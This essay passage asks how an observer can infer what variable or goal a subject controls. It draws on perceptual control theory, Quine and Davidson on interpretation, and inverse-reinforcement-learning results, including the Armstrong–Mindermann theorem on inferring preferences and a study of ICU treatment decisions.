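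One signal may also serve more than one perception. *Direct contribution of the sensory cortex to the judgment of stimulus duration* describes experiments on whether the same activity in a rat's touch cortex underlies its judgements of both a vibration's strength and its duration. If it does, a recording from that area can't show which of the two the rat is using at a given moment, because that depends on what other neurons do with the signal.

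The experimenter's list of variables also limits the result. Kim and colleagues compared each neuron's firing with distance, velocity, acceleration and reward, and labelled the neuron by the best match. They did not include the angle between the mouse's head and the spout, although the "distance" these neurons followed was the spout's distance to the left or right of straight ahead. As long as the spout stays about the same distance in front of the mouse, its angle and sideways distance rise and fall together. Marken tried to separate the same two variables in people tracking a cursor. Moving the spout twice as far forward would roughly halve the angle for a given sideways distance, and the firing rates would then show which of the two the neurons follow.

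## What could justify assuming that the subject perceives as the tester does

A tester needs an assumption from outside the test to choose between candidate variables that her disturbances have not ruled out. She might base it on the biology she shares with the subject, on what he says he is doing, on the principle that people are mostly rational, or on a preference for simple explanations.

### Shared biology

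A human tester and a human subject have nearly the same genes and the same kinds of receptors in their eyes, ears and skin, which is enough to rule out many candidate variables. For example, a lamp that emits yellow light of a single wavelength can look the same as one that mixes red and green, because both have the same effect on each of the eye's three kinds of colour receptor. If a subject with normal colour vision and no instruments keeps a lamp yellow, the tester can be confident that he isn't controlling its wavelength, even if she never swaps the lamps.

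Shared receptors are less helpful when perception depends on learning. In the middle of an Arabic word, the letters for *b* and *n* differ only in whether a dot is below or above the line. Suppose a tester asks two people with identical eyes to keep an Arabic word on a screen unchanged, then changes the typeface or moves one dot. Someone who reads Arabic might ignore the new typeface and correct the dot, while someone who doesn't might do the reverse.

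Moore (2016), in *PCT and Beyond*, objected that perceptual control theory has tended to treat perception as a fairly simple series of transformations of sensory input. He thought it had overlooked generative models, which a brain could use to interpret a sight or sound by working out what could have produced it. If brains use such models, what people perceive depends partly on what they have learned to expect, so two people with the same eyes may perceive different things.

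Powers himself went far beyond receptors, proposing that people have about 11 levels of perception, each built from the levels below. The table gives their usual names, with examples from making tea for a guest.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Intensity | How strongly light affects one spot in the eye |
| 2. Sensation | The brown of the tea |
| 3. Configuration | The shape of the cup |
| 4. Transition | The tea rising in the cup |
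| 5. Event | One complete pour |
| 6. Relationship | The cup being under the spout |
| 7. Category | This being a cup and not a bowl |
| 8. Sequence | Boiling the water before pouring it |
| 9. Program | Adding milk if the guest takes it, and otherwise not |
| 10. Principle | Serving guests first |
| 11. System concept | Being a good host |

In September 1994, Powers explained that in his own experience he could see things without seeing a relationship between them, but could not see the relationship without seeing the things. He therefore placed relationships above configurations and events. His only question was "whether anyone else in the universe experiences the world in the same way."

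Powers expected that if the levels are universal, every undamaged adult would report the same ones. But unless someone defines "undamaged" in advance, a believer could dismiss anyone who reports different levels as damaged. People may also have levels that they don't report. In March of the same year, Powers had pointed out that while typing he was aware of the words on the screen but not of the systems controlling the angles of his joints. He could become aware of much of this by shifting his attention, and added, "I assume that's true of everyone." A person who reports only six levels might therefore have all 11. Powers also wondered whether he had missed a level himself.

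The best-known evidence that doesn't depend on adults' reports comes from babies. Hetty van de Rijt-Plooij and Frans Plooij reported in 1992 that human babies become clingy and fussy at ten fairly predictable ages in their first 20 months. They suggested that each time, a new level of perception was disrupting the baby's existing control. But when Carolina de Weerth and Paul van Geert followed four babies, they did not find the same pattern. Even if the ages are right, we can't tell from crying what a baby has begun to perceive. A more direct method would be to disturb a relationship or a sequence and find the age at which babies first try to correct it.

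Marken and colleagues had students control a shape, a motion or a sequence on a display, which could also help to test the order of the levels in adults. If people build their perception of the sequence from the shapes, nobody should be able to control the sequence when the display is too fast for them to perceive the shapes. But even if everyone has the same levels in the same order, a tester can't assume that a particular subject is controlling area rather than perimeter, since one person can perceive both.

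### What the subject says

A tester who has made only six moves in the coin game may not know whether the subject is making a Z, an N or a rectangle. The subject can tell her in one word. He can also mention a goal that she would never have thought of, such as keeping the coins in alphabetical order, and say whether he plans to switch patterns later.

But she has to interpret his words as well as his actions. The philosopher W.V. Quine gave the classic illustration in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist is living among people whose language no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "Gavagai." The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", and finds that people agree to "Gavagai?" when a rabbit is in view and not otherwise. But whenever a rabbit is in view, so are undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on the rabbit, so "Gavagai" could mean either. Pointing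 doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit is also pointing at part of one.

The linguist might point first to the rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the answer is yes, "gavagai" seems to mean the whole rabbit, because an ear and a foot are different parts. But this conclusion depends on how the linguist translates the word for "same".

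| | First translation | Second translation |
|---|---|---|
| "Gavagai" | Rabbit | Undetached rabbit part |
| The word for "same" | Is identical to | Belongs to the same animal as |
| The linguist's question | Is this rabbit identical to that one? | Does this rabbit part belong to the same animal as that one? |
| Correct answer | Yes | Yes |

The change to one word makes up for the change to the other, much as changing the output constant can make up for changing a control loop's internal scale. Quine went further and concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

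Gareth Evans replied in 1975 that the linguist should also listen to how people combine words. Suppose the rabbit is brown with one white foot, and the linguist points to the foot. If "gavagai" means an undetached rabbit part, people should agree that this is a white gavagai. If they disagree, the linguist has some evidence that the word means "rabbit". A defender of Quine could translate "white" as "part of a white animal", but would probably have to keep adjusting the translations of other words in the same way.

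A tester can also use the subject's actions. Suppose he says that he is keeping a gavagai in a hutch, and the rabbit gets its head and front paws out of the door. If he wants the whole rabbit inside, he will push it back. If any undetached part will do, he can leave it alone, because its back legs are still in the hutch. The tester then knows what he will do when a rabbit is partly out of the hutch, even if she has not translated "gavagai" or even "in".

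The subject's report is most useful when he has chosen his goal consciously. A fielder can say he is trying to catch the ball, but probably not whether he is controlling optical velocity or optical acceleration. The participant in *Just Following Instructions* would presumably have said they were controlling the target's size, although the other disks affected the size they maintained.

### The principle of charity

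In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson asked how anyone could interpret a speaker without already knowing what his words mean or what he believes. In one example, a German speaker called Kurt accepts "Es regnet" as true when it is raining near him. Kurt might take the sentence to mean that it is raining and be right, or take it to mean that the sun is shining and be wrong. Davidson's solution was to assume that speakers are mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards, and then work out what their words must mean. Philosophers call this assumption the *principle of charity*.

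David Lewis's 1974 paper of the same title also dealt with desires. Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. He required that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. But a strange belief and a strange desire can together give someone a good reason to do almost anything. Lewis therefore also required that Karl's beliefs and desires be roughly those the interpreter would have had with Karl's evidence and upbringing.

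Suppose a man comes home to a room at 15°C and turns the thermostat up to 30°C. He might want the room at 30°C and understand how thermostats work, or he might want it at 20°C and believe that a higher setting heats the room faster, which is untrue of an ordinary heating system. The interpreter will conclude that he wants 30°C if she assumes that his beliefs are true, and 20°C if she assumes that his desires are normal. Lewis's version lets her take his history into account. A man who has used a gas cooker has learned that turning a knob further heats food faster, so he could reasonably make this mistake about a thermostat.

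In this case, a tester could wait to see whether he turns the thermostat down when the room reaches 20°C. She needs charity only when she can't find an observation that would answer the question.

Davidson argued that charity is required, because people can be wrong about something only if they are right about a great deal else. Suppose an interpreter decides that a man's word means "rabbit", then finds that he thinks rabbits have four wheels and run on petrol. She would do better to conclude that his word means "car". According to Davidson, if she could find no interpretation on which someone's beliefs were mostly true and consistent, she would have no reason to think that he had beliefs at all.

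Richard Grandy pointed out in 1973 that an interpreter who makes a speaker right as often as possible will sometimes misunderstand him. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of Paul is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. A philosopher out in the garden, where Paul can't see him, is drinking the only martini at the party. Paul's statement would be true if he meant the man in the garden, but he obviously meant the man in front of him.

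Grandy suggested that interpreters should instead assume that a person's beliefs and desires are related to each other and to the world much as their own are. This gives the right answer about Paul because the interpreter knows what she would have seen from where he was standing. But she has assumed the likeness that a tester needs to justify. Stephen Stich argued in 1983 that people rely on someone's similarity to themselves when they attribute beliefs to him, so interpreters who differ from each other may attribute different beliefs to the same person. An interpreter used to ordinary compasses might have wrongly assumed that the Wiltschkos' robins were following polarity.

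Davidson could reply that interpreting anyone already requires some likeness, so an interpreter doesn't have to discover it first. He may be right about speech, but his principle is too general to help with many of a tester's choices. For example, it doesn't help a tester decide whether someone is keeping a rectangle's area or its perimeter constant, because a person doing either can be rational, with true beliefs and ordinary desires.

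### Simplicity

A preference for simple explanations seems more promising, because it doesn't require the tester to assume that the subject is like her, so she can apply it to a cricket as easily as to a person. It also gives her a reason to prefer "an N" to "an N for eight moves, then a rectangle", since the second takes longer to describe in any ordinary language.

Simplicity becomes less reliable when the subject may make mistakes. Suppose a householder leaves the heating on whether the room is cold or warm. A neighbour might say that the householder wants it on only when the room is cold, but forgets to turn it off. The table compares this account with four others. A preference of +1 means that the householder prefers the heating on, and −1 means that he prefers it off.

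| Account | Preference in a cold room | Preference in a warm room | How he decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | +1 | −1 | Does what he prefers in a cold room and the opposite in a warm one |
| Content | +1 | +1 | Always does what he prefers |
| Perverse | −1 | −1 | Always does the opposite of what he prefers |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Leaves the heating on whatever he prefers |
| Forgetful, reversed | −1 | +1 | Does the opposite of what he prefers in a cold room and what he prefers in a warm one |

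All five accounts predict that the heating will stay on in both conditions. The neighbour's account is probably the most believable, but it isn't the simplest, because it has to specify when the householder makes mistakes. (It would also fit a householder who can't feel that the room is warm.) Someone who always chose the simplest account might decide that the householder wants the heating on all the time, and might never conclude that anyone had made a mistake.

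Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this problem into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each state, and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. The behaviour itself is a policy π, which specifies what the person does in each state. An account fits if

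p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy and how the environment works, so watching for longer would reveal nothing new. They prove that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. Without an assumption about the planner, behaviour therefore can't rule out any goal.

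They then ask whether a preference for simplicity would help. They measure the complexity of an account, K, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so anyone who has a program for an account that fits can turn it into a program for π by adding a few lines. With a few more lines, they can turn π into the content, perverse or indifferent account. Therefore, for every account (p, R) that fits,

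K(content account) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is a small constant. The same is true of the perverse and indifferent accounts. The true account can't be simpler than any of these by more than c. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner also takes only a few characters, so the neighbour's account and its reverse are about equally simple.

The result depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the neighbour's whole account could be written as the single character "0". Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a "reasonable" language, in which short programs can carry out steps such as choosing the action with the highest reward. They admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

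They conjectured, with arguments but no proof, that sensible accounts of people are more complex than these three. A sensible account has to include details of when people make mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Slovic and Tversky studied a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments.

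People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simple explanations, that they did not learn from observation. Shared biology could explain why people make the same assumptions, but it wouldn't show that those assumptions are true.

Control theorists avoid part of the problem through their definition of a reference value. If the householder turned the heating back on whenever someone turned it off, a tester would say that having it on was his reference value. The definition rules out the possibility that he was trying to keep it off and failing every time, but she still wouldn't know which variable he was controlling, or whether he would be glad to break the habit.

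### Working out goals and observations together

Economists and machine-learning researchers also try to infer what people want from what they do. In machine learning, this is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count the unknowns for a person who acts to maximise reward. These are the rewards, the person's beliefs about what each action will lead to, and how much the person discounts the future. With two states and two actions, their formula gives 11 unknowns, while the person's behaviour supplies only two independent numbers. (Some of the 11 depend on each other, because probabilities must add up to 1, but there are still too many.)

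Researchers often deal with this by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that the person's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. It serves the same purpose as assuming that the subject perceives as the tester does, because it lets the researcher use her own measurements in place of the person's beliefs.

The tester can also assume the goal and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game. By assuming this and something about the form of the players' beliefs, researchers could infer how the players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. Marken did something similar when he told people to keep a cursor level with a target and then tried to infer how they perceived the gap.

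According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that an observer can identify a person's rewards, except for an added constant, by watching them in two sufficiently different environments. Changing the environment in this way resembles a tester's use of disturbances. But the proof assumes that the observer knows the form of the person's decision-making, an assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann had dropped.

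If the subject can't observe everything, the researcher also needs an *observation function*, which gives the probability of each observation in each state of the world. It is like an input function with noise. Methods for inferring rewards under these conditions usually treat this function as known.

*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) shows how this assumption can go wrong, using a simulated agent that had to reach a target in a partly dark room. The agent's estimate of its position had a typical error of 0.2 times its horizontal distance from a light, so the error fell to zero beside the light. The agent first went towards the light, away from the target, and then to the target.

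Straub and colleagues gave the agent no liking for the light. It goes there to find out its own position, though an observer might think that it likes being there. From 100 simulated journeys, their method correctly estimated the liking as close to zero, and its estimate of the noise was close to the true value of 0.2. An older type of method, which had no model of what the agent could observe, ignored the agent's uncertainty and so wrongly inferred that the agent wanted to be in that part of the room.

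The researchers had to supply a formula in which the noise increased with distance from the light, but the method estimated the numbers in it, so they did not have to assume that the agent saw as well as they did. In their other simulated tasks, the method's typical error in estimating such numbers ranged from 11% to 41%. They warn that when many numbers are unknown, several solutions may fit equally well.

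A tester with access to the room could instead use a disturbance, such as lighting the whole room evenly or giving the agent an accurate reading of its position. An agent that had been going to the light for information should now go straight to the target, while one that liked that part of the room should still make the detour.

Two papers relax other assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) covers a case in which the researcher doesn't know the probabilities of the agent's observations. *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations* (2025) jointly estimates how a system behaves and what its controller minimises, but assumes that the controller is optimal and of a standard type.

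In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) considered what happens when the subject has seen something that the researcher hasn't. Suppose doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the hospital's records leave out blood pressure, a researcher might conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. Or she might conclude that the doctors were right and the records are incomplete. Benac and colleagues say the choice depends on whether she trusts the records or the doctors.

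Benac and colleagues chose to trust the doctors, which is a form of charity. Their method first uses the records alone to find the rewards that best explain the doctors' decisions. It then finds the smallest changes to those rewards, for each patient separately, that would make the remaining decisions look nearly optimal. The size of these changes indicates how much information may be missing. For the size to be meaningful, they had to fix how the missing information could affect the rewards. Otherwise, they could have made the changes as small as they liked by giving the missing information more weight.

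They applied the method to records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. When the model could use only the time, it matched 55% of the clinicians' decisions before the changes and 90% after them, and the changes averaged 13.7 in size. When it could also use 14 clinical measurements, it matched 63% before and 89% after, and the average size fell to 5.6. Adding only measurements that were poor predictors of treatment barely reduced the size of the changes, which suggests that the size reflects missing information relevant to the decisions. But the method can't recover what the clinicians saw, and if some of their decisions were mistakes, it will count them as missing information.
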